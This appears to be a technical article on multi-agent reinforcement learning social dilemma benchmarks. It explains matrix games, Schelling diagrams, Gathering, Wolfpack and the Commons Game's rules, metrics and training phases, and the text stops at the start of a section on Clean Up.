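# Social dilemma benchmarks: the Commons Game and its extension to several objectives and resource types

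## Social dilemmas, from matrix games to games played over time

In a social dilemma, each participant can sometimes do better by acting selfishly, but all do worse if everyone acts selfishly than if everyone cooperates. The usual example is overfishing, where an extra boat earns its owner money but too many boats deplete the fish. Social dilemma benchmarks simulate these incentives. Researchers put several artificial agents in a small simulated world with shared resources, reward each agent separately, and observe what happens to the resources and the group. The best-known benchmark is the Commons Game of 2017, in which apples grow back only near other apples.

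The theory behind these worlds is much older than the simulations. It starts from games with two players, two moves and four payoffs.

### Three games with four payoffs

Two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each gets R, the reward. If both defect, each gets P, the punishment. If only one defects, the defector gets T, the temptation, and the cooperator gets S, the sucker's payoff. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the three classic cases with the numbers below. The last two columns follow by subtraction.

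| Game | R | S | T | P | Greed (T − R) | Fear (P − S) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chicken | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Stag Hunt | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | −1 | 1 |

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a player scores one point more by defecting, whatever the other player does. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other. Swerving counts as cooperation, and the worst result comes when neither swerves, so a player who expects the other to drive straight on should swerve. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters can catch a stag together or go after a hare alone. A hunter does no better by deserting a partner who hunts the stag, but one who hunts the stag alone catches nothing.

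A matrix game is a social dilemma when its payoffs satisfy four conditions:

1. R > P: mutual cooperation beats mutual defection.
2. R > S: mutual cooperation beats cooperating with a defector.
3. 2R > T + S: mutual cooperation beats taking turns at exploiting each other.
4. T > R (greed), or P > S (fear), or both.

The third condition ensures that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by steadily cooperating. If T were 7 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, players who took turns would average 3.5 points each, more than the 3 they get from steady cooperation. It would then be odd to call steady cooperation the best outcome for the pair.

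The fourth condition creates the dilemma. Greed is the gain from exploiting a cooperator, and fear is the loss a player avoids by not cooperating with a defector. *Greed and Fear in Network Reciprocity*, a study of cooperation among organisations, uses both terms only for differences between payoffs, not for feelings, so they also apply to a learning program. The right remedy depends on which of the two is present. A guarantee against exploitation would resolve the Stag Hunt but would not help in Chicken, where there is no fear to remove.

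The Prisoner's Dilemma, Stag Hunt and Chicken also differ in their Nash equilibria. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of choices from which no player gains by switching alone. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) point out in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* that the Prisoner's Dilemma has only one in pure strategies, mutual defection. The Stag Hunt has two, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. In the pure-strategy equilibria of Chicken, one player cooperates and the other defects.

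### Public goods and common-pool resources

Dilemmas with more than two people come in two broad kinds. In a public goods dilemma, people cooperate by making a personal sacrifice to provide something everybody can enjoy, such as a dyke. In a commons dilemma, the resource already exists, and people cooperate by resisting the temptation to take too much of it. Such a resource is called a common-pool resource, meaning that it is hard to keep anyone from using it and whatever one person takes is gone for the rest.

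Hughes and colleagues built a public goods game, Clean Up, in which agents must clear waste from a river before apples will grow, and a commons game, Harvest, which descends from the Commons Game. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) instead classifies both as common-pool resource games. Both classifications can be defended, because Clean Up has features of each kind. The clean river is a public good, but an apple feeds only the agent that reaches it first.

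### What the matrix leaves out

A table of four payoffs leaves out much of what people face in a real social dilemma. A fishing crew that has decided to spare the stock, for example, still has to work out where to fish, when to stop, and how to respond to boats that keep fishing. Leibo and colleagues point out that real dilemmas unfold over time, and that cooperation is a property of a whole course of behaviour and comes in degrees. They add that people act on partial information, but can see something of what others are starting to do and react to it. The most important difference, according to *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning* (Du, Leibo and colleagues, 2023), is that a player must learn an entire policy, a rule for choosing actions from observations, whether to cooperate or to defect. Experiments on people have a similar gap. *Beyond the matrix*, by Hertz, Köster and colleagues,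 criticises their lean designs, which use discrete actions and leave little scope for varying the environment.

The standard replacement for the matrix is the partially observed Markov game. Hughes and colleagues give it these parts:

- $N$ players and a set of states $\mathcal{S}$. A state is a full snapshot of the world, for instance the position of every agent and every apple.
- An observation function $O: \mathcal{S} \times \{1,\dots,N\} \to \mathbb{R}^d$, which gives each player a limited view of the state as a list of $d$ numbers.
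- A set of actions $\mathcal{A}^i$ for each player $i$, such as moving, turning or firing a beam.
- A transition function $\mathcal{T}$, where $\mathcal{T}(s' \mid s, \vec{a})$ is the chance that state $s$ gives way to state $s'$ when the players' actions, taken together, are $\vec{a}$.
- A separate reward function $r^i$ for each player, where $r^i(s, \vec{a})$ is the number of points that player $i$ gets when the actions $\vec{a}$ meet the state $s$.

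Player $i$ follows a policy $\pi^i$, which maps its observations to probabilities over its actions, and tries to maximise its expected long-term payoff:

$$V^i = \mathbb{E}\left[r^i_0 + \gamma\, r^i_1 + \gamma^2\, r^i_2 + \dots\right]$$

Here $r^i_t$ is player $i$'s reward at step $t$, and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 100 steps away has about 37% of the weight of an immediate one. $V^i$ depends on the policies of all players, so an agent's best policy can change as the others learn. A matrix game is the special case with a single state that every player sees.

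Leibo and colleagues extend the matrix-game inequalities to two-player Markov games. They choose one set of policies that count as cooperation and another that count as defection, and use the long-term payoffs when these policies play each other as R, S, T and P. If the four inequalities hold from some starting state, the Markov game is a sequential social dilemma. Many policies belong to neither set. For example, a researcher who classifies policies by aggressiveness counts those below one threshold as cooperative and those above a higher threshold as defecting, and leaves out those in between.

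With more players a two-by-two table no longer suffices. Hughes and colleagues write $R_c(\ell)$ for the average payoff of the cooperators, and $R_d(\ell)$ for that of the defectors, in a group with $\ell$ cooperators. A game with $N$ players is a sequential social dilemma when:

1. $R_c(N) > R_d(0)$: all cooperating beats all defecting.
2. $R_c(N) > R_c(0)$: all cooperating beats being the lone cooperator among defectors.
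3. Fear holds, $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for small enough $i$, or greed holds, $R_d(i) > R_c(i)$ for large enough $i$, or both.

The rule against taking turns (2R > T + S) has no counterpart here, so a game can qualify even if the group earns most when some members defect. This suits a game like Clean Up, where nobody would be left to pick apples if all five agents cleaned the river.

Hughes and colleagues also call a dilemma intertemporal if defecting is the best choice over a short enough horizon, whatever the others do. The harm comes late, so an agent has to connect it with something it did much earlier.

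These definitions all assume that the players are in identical positions. For two unequal players, *Fairness over Equality* (2026) requires the greed inequality, or the fear inequality, to hold for each player separately.

### How to read a Schelling diagram

In 1973, the economist Thomas Schelling described a way to plot such games. The horizontal axis shows how many of the *other* players cooperate. One curve shows a player's average return from cooperating, and a second shows its average return from defecting.

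In an invented example, five households draw water from one canal, and each decides whether to spend time clearing silt. Payoffs are in sacks of grain per household.

| Other households that clear silt | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from clearing | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Return from staying home | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 |

Each column shows one household's choice when the behaviour of the other four is fixed. In every column, the household gets four more sacks by staying home. This gap is fear at the left edge (6 against 2), where no other household works, and greed at the right edge (18 against 14), where all the others do. The game is therefore a five-player Prisoner's Dilemma, and in its only equilibrium nobody clears the canal. Both rows rise from left to right because each household that works gives three sacks to each of the other four. The village harvests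 30 sacks in total if nobody works and 70 if everybody does. The first two conditions also hold, since a household gets more when everybody works (14) than when nobody does (6) or when it works alone (2).

The table also shows the minimum viable coalition size, which Du and colleagues define as the smallest number of cooperators who each do better than they would if everyone defected. If two households clear silt, they get 5 sacks each, less than the 6 they would get if no one cleared it. If three do, they get 8 each, so the minimum is three. A larger minimum generally means that the dilemma takes more coordination to resolve.

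If the canal instead fails completely when nobody works, each household in the idle village harvests 0 sacks rather than 6, and the other payoffs stay the same. A lone worker now does better with 2 sacks than by staying idle, so fear is gone. Greed remains because everyone else still prefers to stay home. The curves cross, and play settles with exactly one household working, which makes this a five-player game of Chicken. *Efficient Adaptation in Mixed-Motive Environments via Hierarchical Opponent Modeling and Planning* (2024) has a snowdrift game with the same structure, where shovelling is the best choice if nobody else shovels and free-riding is best otherwise. In a Stag Hunt the curves cross the other way, so cooperating is the better choice only once enough others cooperate.

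Read literally, $R_c(0)$ is the average payoff of the cooperators in a group that has none, so it must mean the payoff of a lone cooperator. Comparing $R_d(i)$ with $R_c(i)$ likewise makes sense only if $i$ counts cooperating co-players. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026) avoid this ambiguity in *OpenSocialJax*, a benchmark for language models, by defining $C(x) = R_c(x+1)$ and $D(x) = R_d(x)$, where $x$ is the number of cooperating co-players, and comparing the two at the same $x$.

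This mistake can lead someone to find greed where there is none. Adding five sacks to every entry in the original row for clearing makes it 7, 10, 13, 16, 19. Clearing silt is then the better choice in every column, so there is no dilemma. But someone who counts cooperators in the whole group will, at four cooperators, compare the idler's 18 with the 16 of a worker who has only three working neighbours, and infer greed from the difference.

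### Gathering and Wolfpack

The payoffs were given in the canal example, but in a simulated world someone has to find them by producing cooperators and defectors and letting them play. Leibo and colleagues did this for two small grid worlds.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each. A collected apple reappears after a fixed delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice drops out for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing, so the only reason to shoot is to have the apples to oneself. Defection here means aggression, measured as the rate of beam use while both players were present.

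In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a set distance (the capture radius) gets a reward, which is larger if both are close. The rationale is that two wolves can guard a carcass from scavengers better than one. Defection means hunting alone, and cooperation is measured by the average number of wolves present at a capture. The agents learned to cooperate either by meeting up first and then hunting together, or by finding the prey and waiting beside it for the other wolf.

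Each agent learned by trial and error with its own deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates the future reward from each action. Each agent treated the other as part of the environment and did not reason about what the other was learning. Episodes lasted 1,000 steps.

After 40 million training steps in Gathering, agents were highly aggressive where apples came back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and less aggressive where apples were plentiful or a hit removed the rival only briefly. These differences appeared early in training and mostly persisted. When further training changed how often agents used the beam, they almost always used it more. In Wolfpack, a higher bonus for joint captures and a larger capture radius led to more wolves per capture.

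The researchers used these differences to form two sets of policies, cooperators and defectors. In Gathering, the cooperators were agents trained with plentiful resources and low conflict costs, and the defectors were agents trained with scarce resources and high conflict costs. In Wolfpack, the cooperators had trained in worlds with a large radius and bonus, and the defectors in worlds with a small radius and bonus. The researchers then drew policies from the two sets, had them play an episode against each other, and entered the rewards in the matching cells of a two-by-two table. They repeated this until the averages settled. These averages are estimates of R, S, T and P, and they form an empirical payoff matrix for a game that isn't defined by one.

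Most of the Gathering settings that turned out to be social dilemmas were Prisoner's Dilemmas. Greed came from the chance to remove the rival and eat all the apples. Fear arose because two aggressive players tend to take turns knocking each other out, so each gets some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful player facing an aggressive one never does. Wolfpack produced all three classic games, depending on the settings. The paper's introduction oversimplifies these results by describing both worlds as Prisoner's Dilemmas.

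Other researchers produce cooperators differently. Hughes and colleagues changed the environment so that some agents could not pick apples in sparse areas, or could not clean. Guo and colleagues prompted language models to play a role, caring either about the group or only about their own score. A Schelling diagram or payoff matrix therefore describes a game together with one method of producing cooperators, and a different method could change the curves.

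In the 2017 paper, Leibo and colleagues changed the learners while keeping the environments the same. Agents that gave more weight to the future defected more readily in both games. In Gathering, this is probably because shooting a rival brings a reward only later, when the shooter can pick apples undisturbed, so learning to do it takes some patience. The effect vanished when apples were so abundant that no single agent could keep up with them. Giving agents a larger store of past experience (a million remembered steps rather than 100,000) reduced defection in both games, because they got more practice at dodging the beam in Gathering and at joining up in Wolfpack.

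Larger networks made agents more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that extra capacity favoured whichever behaviour was harder to learn. In Gathering this was defection, because hitting a moving rival requires attention to the other player, whereas picking apples peacefully hardly does. In Wolfpack it was cooperation, because only a lone hunter can ignore its partner.

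The best argument for sequential games is that two worlds that can share a Prisoner's Dilemma matrix responded in opposite ways to the same change in the learner. One could not have predicted this from the four payoffs. If sequential games only added realistic detail to the matrix and led to the same conclusions, the matrix would be preferable, as the paper concedes.

These are early results from very small agents. The default network had two hidden layers of 32 units each, and the comparison covers only two network sizes in two games. Leibo and colleagues suggest reading network size as cognitive capacity, which seems doubtful at this scale. The finding is also not a sound basis for predicting how a large language model would behave in either game.

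### Unwilling or unable?

Because results in a sequential game depend on how hard a behavior is to learn, the score alone does not show whether agents were unwilling to cooperate or unable to. Agents that defect in a matrix game have chosen to, but agents that hunt alone in Wolfpack may be responding to the payoffs or may never have learned to hunt together. The payoff matrices have the same problem. A Gathering agent trained where resources were plentiful has had little chance to learn how to handle an attacker, so its poor result against one reflects inexperience as well as restraint. In lecture slides on models of cooperation, Barfuss (2025) describes multi-agent learning as rich but also obscure: highly random, computationally intensive and hard to interpret.

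Leibo and colleagues reply that real dilemmas are mixed in this way. People often learn whether to cooperate at the same time as they learn how, and either cooperating or defecting may be harder to carry out. Learning to cooperate with a partner bent on defecting can also be difficult. A fishery can collapse because its users were greedy, or because nobody managed to work out a quota that people kept to. A model that assumes competence from the start cannot represent the second case.

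The reply justifies studying the mixture, but it does not help diagnose a particular failure. For that, some experiments separate the mixture's parts. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) places language models in a setting where the sender loses nothing by sharing information with others and the best joint behaviour is strategically trivial. If agents still fail to help there, neither temptation nor a complicated game can be the reason. Without temptation, the setting is not a social dilemma, but it is a useful control for one. In a true dilemma, the practical course is to record what the agents do as well as what they earn, as Leibo and colleagues did with beam use and wolves per capture.

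## The Commons Game: apples that grow back only if some are left

In the Commons Game, a picked apple grows back only if other apples remain nearby, and a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the episode ends. In Gathering, by contrast, players can fight over the apples but cannot use them up, because a picked apple always reappears after a fixed delay. Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) introduced the Commons Game in *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* as a model of fisheries, pastures, groundwater basins and irrigation systems. They call the apples on the map the stock and the apples that grow back the flow, and the size of the flow depends on the stock.

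### The rules

The world is a grid with apples, walls and players, and each apple is worth one point. An agent sees part of the map as a small colour image covering 20 squares ahead of it and 10 squares to either side. It has eight actions: step forward, backward, left or right, turn left or right, fire a beam, and stand still. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, after which the map returns to its initial state.

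The beam is five squares wide. The paper's appendix gives its length as 20 squares, but the caption of the main training figure gives 10. An agent caught in the beam disappears from the map for 25 steps, which Perolat and colleagues call tagging. Neither agent gains or loses points directly, but the tagged agent can't pick apples during that time, and the tagger spends time chasing and aiming.

Twelve agents play at once, each learning independently with its own small deep Q-network, as in Gathering. They act entirely at random at first, and about one action in ten is still random later in training. Each agent sees itself in blue and all the others in red, so it cannot tell one rival from another. Its choices also depend only on the current image, so it cannot reward a particular neighbour for restraint or punish one for greed.

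### What one apple costs

On each step, an empty site grows a new apple with probability $p$, which depends on the number of apples within a radius of two squares, as the table shows. If that number stays the same, the average wait is $1/p$ steps, and the chance of regrowth within 25 steps (the length of one time-out) is $1 - (1-p)^{25}$.

| Apples nearby | Chance per step ($p$) | Average wait | Chance within 25 steps |
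|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | never | 0% |
| 1 or 2 | 0.01 | 100 steps | 22% |
| 3 or 4 | 0.05 | 20 steps | 72% |
| 5 or more | 0.1 | 10 steps | 93% |

The chance that an apple regrows changes in jumps as the number of nearby apples changes, so some apples matter much more than others. If the number of apples near an empty site falls from four to three, the chance stays the same, but if it falls from three to two, the average wait for a new apple becomes five times as long.

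In a plus-shaped clump of five sites, far from any others, every site lies within two squares of the other four. If three sites hold apples and two are empty, each empty site has three apples nearby, and the clump produces a new apple every ten steps on average. If an agent picks one of the three, two apples and three empty sites remain, and it takes about 34 steps for the clump to get back to three apples. An agent that picked only new apples would have collected about 3.4 in that time.

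A lone agent therefore does better by leaving the third apple. But if twelve agents share the new apples equally, each can expect only 0.28 of an apple from waiting, compared with a whole apple from taking it now. An agent that leaves the apple also can't be sure that the next agent to pass will leave it too.

### The experiments on people

The game closely follows experiments that Marco Janssen, the political scientist Elinor Ostrom and others ran on people. In *Effect of rule choice in dynamic interactive spatial commons*, Janssen, Goldstone and colleagues (2008) had groups of five students share an on-screen grid of 20 by 50 cells. The students moved with the arrow keys and earned one cent for each token they collected. An empty cell's chance of growing a new token was proportional to the share of its eight neighbours that held one, so, as in the Commons Game, a cell with no neighbouring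 tokens stayed empty.

All 33 groups stripped the grid in the first round, taking 82 seconds on average, and then had to look at an empty screen for another two and a half to three minutes. Each person collected about 180 tokens, but could have collected about 540 if the group had followed the researchers' rule of thumb of keeping the grid half full.

Some groups then played a round with private plots. Each participant got a fifth of the grid, and each time someone took a token from another plot, there was a 10% chance that the computer would fine them. Where a majority paid to introduce the plots, people collected 278 tokens each, against 178 where the vote failed, and the tokens lasted 290 seconds rather than 86. The plots worked about as well when the experimenters imposed them. When the plots were abolished for a third round, these groups still collected more tokens than in the first,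 but divided them less equally.

*Lab Experiments for the Study of Social-Ecological Systems* (Janssen, Holahan, Lee and Ostrom, 2010) tested fines and text chat on a similar grid. A player could pay one token to take two away from someone else. Groups that could neither fine nor chat used up the tokens in about 90 seconds. Fines alone did not increase the harvest. Chatting before a round did, and in groups that chatted but never had fines, the benefit lasted after the chat ended. The researchers suggest that unexplained fines are hard to interpret, because the player fined cannot know whether the offence was picking too fast, too much or in the wrong place. *TURFS in the lab* (Janssen and Ostrom, 2008) also found that groups rapidly depleted the resource if they could not communicate, and that people used communication sessions to agree on informal rules.

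Perolat and colleagues replaced the fine with the time-out beam. They argue that this is more realistic because the beam affects the game itself and not only the scores. NIPS 2017 accepted the paper and published its peer reviews. One reviewer could not see why a time-out was more realistic rather than just a different incentive, and wanted to see both versions compared, but the paper does not compare them.

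A fined player keeps picking apples, whereas a tagged agent is removed from the map for 25 steps. Tagging therefore eases pressure on the stock even if no agent learns restraint. Some later work went back to fines. *Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning* (2020) uses a variant called HarvestPatch, in which an agent loses one point for firing the beam and 50 for being hit by it.

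### Four measures of a group

A single agent's return is enough to track how well its training is going, but no single number is enough for twelve agents whose interests conflict, so Perolat and colleagues define four measures. $N$ is the number of agents, $T$ the number of steps in the episode, and $R^i$ agent $i$'s return. $t^i$ is the average step at which agent $i$ eats an apple, and $k^i$ is the number of steps it spends in time-outs. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ stands for an average.

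$$\text{Efficiency:}\quad U = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{R^1 + \dots + R^N}{T}\right]$$

$$\text{Equality:}\quad E = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i<j} |R^i - R^j|}{N\,(R^1 + \dots + R^N)}$$

$$\text{Sustainability:}\quad S = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{t^1 + \dots + t^N}{N}\right]$$

$$\text{Peace:}\quad P = N - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{k^1 + \dots + k^N}{T}\right]$$

The sum in the equality formula takes in each pair of agents once.

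Efficiency is the number of apples the whole group eats per step. If twelve agents eat 50 apples each in 1,000 steps, efficiency is 0.6, and it would still be 0.6 if one agent ate all 600.

Equality is one minus the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. Suppose three agents have returns of 90, 60 and 30. The gaps between each pair are 30, 60 and 30, which add up to 120. The Gini coefficient is this sum divided by the number of agents times their total return, 3 × 180 = 540, so equality is 1 − 120/540, or about 0.78. It would be 1 if all three had the same return, and 1/3 if one agent got everything.

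Returns of 9, 6 and 3 also give 0.78, so equality doesn't measure how much there was to share. All the methods that *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026) compared on Harvest, a descendant of the Commons Game, had high equality, but two of them left hardly any apples on the map. Equality within single episodes also doesn't show whether the same agent always comes out ahead or a different one does each time.

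"Sustainability" may be the most misleading name of the four, because the formula measures when agents eat apples, not how many remain. In a 1,000-step episode, agents that pick steadily and keep the stock intact score about 500, while agents that wait until step 600 and then strip the map bare by step 800 score about 700. A high score therefore doesn't mean that any apples are left. Stripping the map isn't necessarily bad play, since the best strategy in Janssen's 2010 experiment was to keep the grid half full for most of the round and collect everything just before the end.

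The metric also gives every agent the same weight, regardless of how many apples it eats. If one agent eats 100 apples at step 500 on average and another eats a single apple at step 900, sustainability is 700, although the average apple was eaten at about step 504. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2019) instead averages over apples and expresses the result as a share of the episode, so eating apples at a constant rate throughout the episode scores 0.5.

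Peace is the average number of agents that are not in a time-out. With twelve agents and 1,000 steps, each full time-out lowers it by 0.025. A value of 9 means that three agents are in a time-out on average, which takes about 120 hits per episode. The value is the same whether those hits are spread across all agents or always fall on the same three. Peace can also be high because agents have learned to stay away from a territory whose holder would shoot them.

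Papers sometimes use the same metric names for different formulas, so comparing their results requires checking the formulas. Hughes and colleagues kept efficiency, equality and sustainability but, for Clean Up, counted the waste cells that agents cleaned. *Phi-Actor-Critic* (2026) reports a "Sustainability Index" that multiplies equality by the group's total return and does not account for time. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which tests language models on a shared resource, measures how long the stock stays above a threshold, which is closer to the ordinary meaning of sustainability.

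### Naïvety, tragedy and maturity

Perolat and colleagues first put a single agent on a small map, where it learned to pick sustainably and came close to the best possible route. This helps clarify whether agents that fail to cooperate are unwilling or unable to do so. A network of this kind can evidently learn to spare apples when it alone benefits, but sparing them among eleven moving rivals may be harder to learn.

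With many agents on a large open map, training went through three phases. The first, which Perolat and colleagues call naïvety, lasted about 900 episodes. At first the agents wandered at random and ate whatever apples they came across. They picked so inefficiently that the stock stayed healthy, and the group's total harvest was close to the highest it would reach. They found that tagging brought them nothing and soon stopped doing it, so peace rose.

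During this phase the agents gradually learned to head for the densest patches. By about episode 900 they were so good at it that the apples had no time to grow back, and the second phase, tragedy, began. At the worst point, the agents ran out of apples about halfway through each episode and collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random. Returns fell because each agent had become better at picking apples, not because the agents had failed to learn.

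The third phase, maturity, began around episode 1,500. Agents learned to tag rivals when apples were scarce and take the apples those rivals would otherwise have eaten. They then began to tag each other even when apples were more and more plentiful. Peace fell steadily, while efficiency and sustainability recovered and ended slightly above their original levels. The stock of apples now lasted the whole episode.

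Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment with the beam disabled to check what tagging contributed. The agents often used up the apples before the episode ended, and sustainability finished considerably lower than with tagging.

The exact episode numbers don't deserve too much weight, because the figure's caption still doesn't give the number of runs averaged in the training curves, even though a NIPS reviewer asked for it.

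The recovery also seems to depend on the learning algorithm. Caftory, Zemach and colleagues (2026), in *Why Study Emergent Behavior When You Can Regulate It?*, reproduced the 2017 results with deep Q-networks. But when they used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which is more widely used today, their agents never got out of the tragedy, even with longer training and different settings. They suspect the reason is that PPO learns only from recent play, which contains few examples of a healthy stock once every agent grabs what it can. A deep Q-network learns from a store of older experience, which may still include some. They did not test this explanation directly, but their result shows that trial and error does not always lead from tragedy to maturity.

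### Territories and walls

If an agent could keep others out of part of the map, it would have the same reason to spare apples there as the lone agent on the small map. Perolat and colleagues tested this by letting only one of twelve agents use the beam. That agent learned to control a territory and shoot at agents that entered it. It moved over a smaller part of the map than the others, kept a healthy stock of apples there, and collected more than they did. The eleven agents without a beam mostly failed to pick sustainably and depleted the rest of the map.

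In the next experiment, all twelve agents had the beam, and they played on four maps. In the first, walls divided the apples into regions with a single entrance each. The second also had single entrances, but the apples in one region were closer together and so grew back faster. In the third, each region had two additional entrances. The fourth had no walls.

Inequality was higher on the two maps with single entrances, where one agent could more easily keep the rest out. The first agent to learn to do this took most of the apples for a long time. The others eventually caught up on the map with equal regions, but never did on the map with one richer region. Learning first gave no such advantage on the map with several entrances or the map without walls.

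Janssen and colleagues got a different result with private plots, perhaps because everyone received a plot of the same size and the computer enforced the borders. In the Commons Game, the borders depend on who learns to shoot first and how many doors there are to guard. Hertz and colleagues make a similar comparison. People who can talk but cannot punish each other divide the space into equal regions, while territories held by tagging sustain the apples but produce more inequality.

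### Taggers and non-taggers

Perolat and colleagues also simulated groups with different numbers of taggers (agents whose policies used the beam) and non-taggers, and used the results to draw Schelling diagrams for the game.

After 500 training episodes, replacing a tagger with a non-tagger lowered the returns of everyone else. After 3,000 episodes, taggers did better than non-taggers whatever the others did, so in the only equilibrium all twelve players tag. But the group collected the most apples with seven non-taggers and five taggers, although a NIPS reviewer thought six non-taggers looked slightly better in the plot. With more than five non-taggers, replacing another tagger with a non-tagger helped the remaining taggers and hurt the other non-taggers. The likely reason is that the taggers then had fewer rivals who could tag them, while more non-taggers had to share the unprotected part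 of the map.

The diagram does not support treating non-taggers as cooperators and taggers as defectors. The group does not do best when nobody tags, because non-taggers eat too many apples. The agents that Hughes and colleagues made unable to pick apples in sparse areas are much closer to what most people would call cooperators in a commons.

### Is maturity cooperation?

Perolat and colleagues explain that the stock recovers in the third phase, maturity, because tagging removes agents from the map. The number of agents active at any moment falls below what the environment can support, so those remaining can pick freely without exhausting the apples. In one sense the agents have solved the dilemma, but none of them has to show restraint.

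Janssen and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with people, who had no beam. In the first round, the groups with the most uneven shares collected the most tokens. These groups included people who moved slowly and took few tokens, which gave the tokens more time to grow back for the others. The researchers did not count this as collaboration or coordination.

Some real communities, however, protect a commons by excluding others. The 2017 paper cites lobster fisheries that divide the water into territories. The single tagger also showed a kind of restraint by keeping its own patch healthy, though it benefited from doing so. Perolat and colleagues conclude that trial and error without advanced cognitive abilities may sometimes be enough to sustain a commons. That is a fair reading of their results, as long as we don't take "sustain" to mean "cooperate".

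One reviewer was sceptical of the links to human cognition because the agents cannot bargain or negotiate. The experiments on people give this objection some support, since talking helped groups keep their resource and fines without talking did not. Agents in the Commons Game can hurt each other but cannot make agreements, so the game leaves out what worked best in the laboratory. The reviewer also doubted that the game needed deep learning, since the networks were small and a simpler linear method would probably have been enough.

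Two experiments would help show how much restraint the mature agents have learned. The first would switch off the beam after training, with the policies fixed, to test whether the stock survives. The 2017 run without tagging did not test this, because its agents never had a beam during training. The second would take agents from the tragedy phase and remove some of them at random for 25 steps at a time. If the stock recovered just as well, the absences alone would explain the recovery.

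It would also help to record which apples the agents pick. *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas* approximates how sustainable it is to take an apple by counting the other apples within two squares of it, capped at three. Restrained agents would tend to avoid apples with low counts, which none of the four group metrics would reveal.

### How researchers use the game today

The reviewers asked Perolat and colleagues to release their code. Other programmers have since written open-source versions, including one that lets users change the number of agents and how far they see. Most later papers call the game Harvest or Commons Harvest, and the rules vary. In HarvestPatch, for example, the apples grow in separate patches, and a group can harvest forever as long as nobody eats the last apple in a patch. The Melting Pot test suite has several variants. In the OpenHarvest game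 of Guo and colleagues, regrowth still depends on nearby apples, but an agent that is hit loses 12 steps instead of 25.

The four metrics have lasted too. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (2026) reports all of them for a version with twelve agents. Caftory and colleagues go further and use them to train the agents. After each episode, a program calculates the chosen metric, such as efficiency, and compares pairs of episodes to see which did better. A neural network shared by all agents then learns to predict rewards for individual actions, so that the better episode of a pair gets the higher total. If the predicted totals are $s_x$ and $s_y$, the network's probability that episode $x$ is the better one is

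$$P(x \succ y) = \frac{e^{s_x}}{e^{s_x} + e^{s_y}}$$

For instance, totals of 3 and 2 give a probability of 73%. The agents now learn from these predicted rewards instead of from the apples.

With this method, PPO agents escaped the tragedy of the commons. In one variant, the network learned to give a lower reward for eating an apple with no others around it, although nobody had programmed the regrowth rule into it. In the other, training for efficiency alone made the group steadily less equal. Training for efficiency multiplied by equality kept equality high without reducing efficiency. The results come from five runs in a single environment, and Caftory and colleagues present them as a proof of concept.

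The weaknesses of the metrics matter more here than in 2017, when Perolat and colleagues used them to describe the behaviour of agents that were not trained to maximise them. An agent trained to maximise sustainability, as the 2017 formula defines it, could score well by eating nothing until late in the episode. Combining sustainability with efficiency reduces the incentive to do this, but the combined score still does not count the apples left at the end.

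In *Learning Incentive Structures for Cooperative Resilience in Multi-Agent Systems under Social Dilemmas*, Chacon-Chamorro, Giraldo and Quijano (2026) use a small version of the Commons Game, with two agents on an 8-by-8 grid and a single tree with 16 apples. Both agents see the whole grid. They study what they call cooperative resilience, the ability of a group to maintain its collective well-being when something goes wrong.

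The researchers began with 500 episodes of random play and removed some of the apples halfway through each one. They scored each episode by comparing it with undisturbed play on four indicators: how much each agent had eaten, how many apples were available, how unequal the agents' consumption was, and how long agents went without food. The final score is the harmonic mean of the results, so a single bad result lowers it sharply. For example, results of 1, 1, 1 and 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.8 but a harmonic mean of 0.5. The researchers used the ranking of the episodes to infer a reward function that gives higher totals to the more resilient ones. They then trained agents with PPO on a mixture of this reward and the usual point per apple.

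The test episodes lasted 5,000 steps and contained three disruptions. Apples disappeared at step 1,250, regrowth slowed temporarily from step 2,500, and one agent moved at random between steps 3,750 and 3,900. Agents trained on the mixed reward ate the last apple in 13.2% of 500 episodes, much less often than agents trained on apples alone. They also ate more in total. One agent roamed most of the grid while the other stayed near the right-hand edge, so they got in each other's way less.

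A larger test had four agents and three trees on a 16-by-16 grid. Agents trained on the mixed reward ate the last apple in 6 of 50 episodes, compared with 25 for ordinary PPO agents and all 50 for agents that moved at random. They scored higher on resilience than the ordinary PPO agents (0.889 versus 0.814), but the difference was not statistically significant.

The researchers acknowledge that the successful reward relied on features they chose by hand, such as the number of apples left and how densely they grew around each agent. These features already contain much of what an agent needs to know about the regrowth rule. In the original game, an agent had to work out the rule from a partial view of the map while eleven others were eating the apples.

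## Clean Up: paying to maintain a shared resource

In Clean Up, apples grow only if agents keep removing waste from a river, whereas an agent in the Commons Game can protect the apples by doing nothing. In 2018, Hughes and colleagues used Clean Up and Harvest, their version of the Commons Game, to test whether agents cooperate better when inequality lowers their reward.

### The river and the apple field

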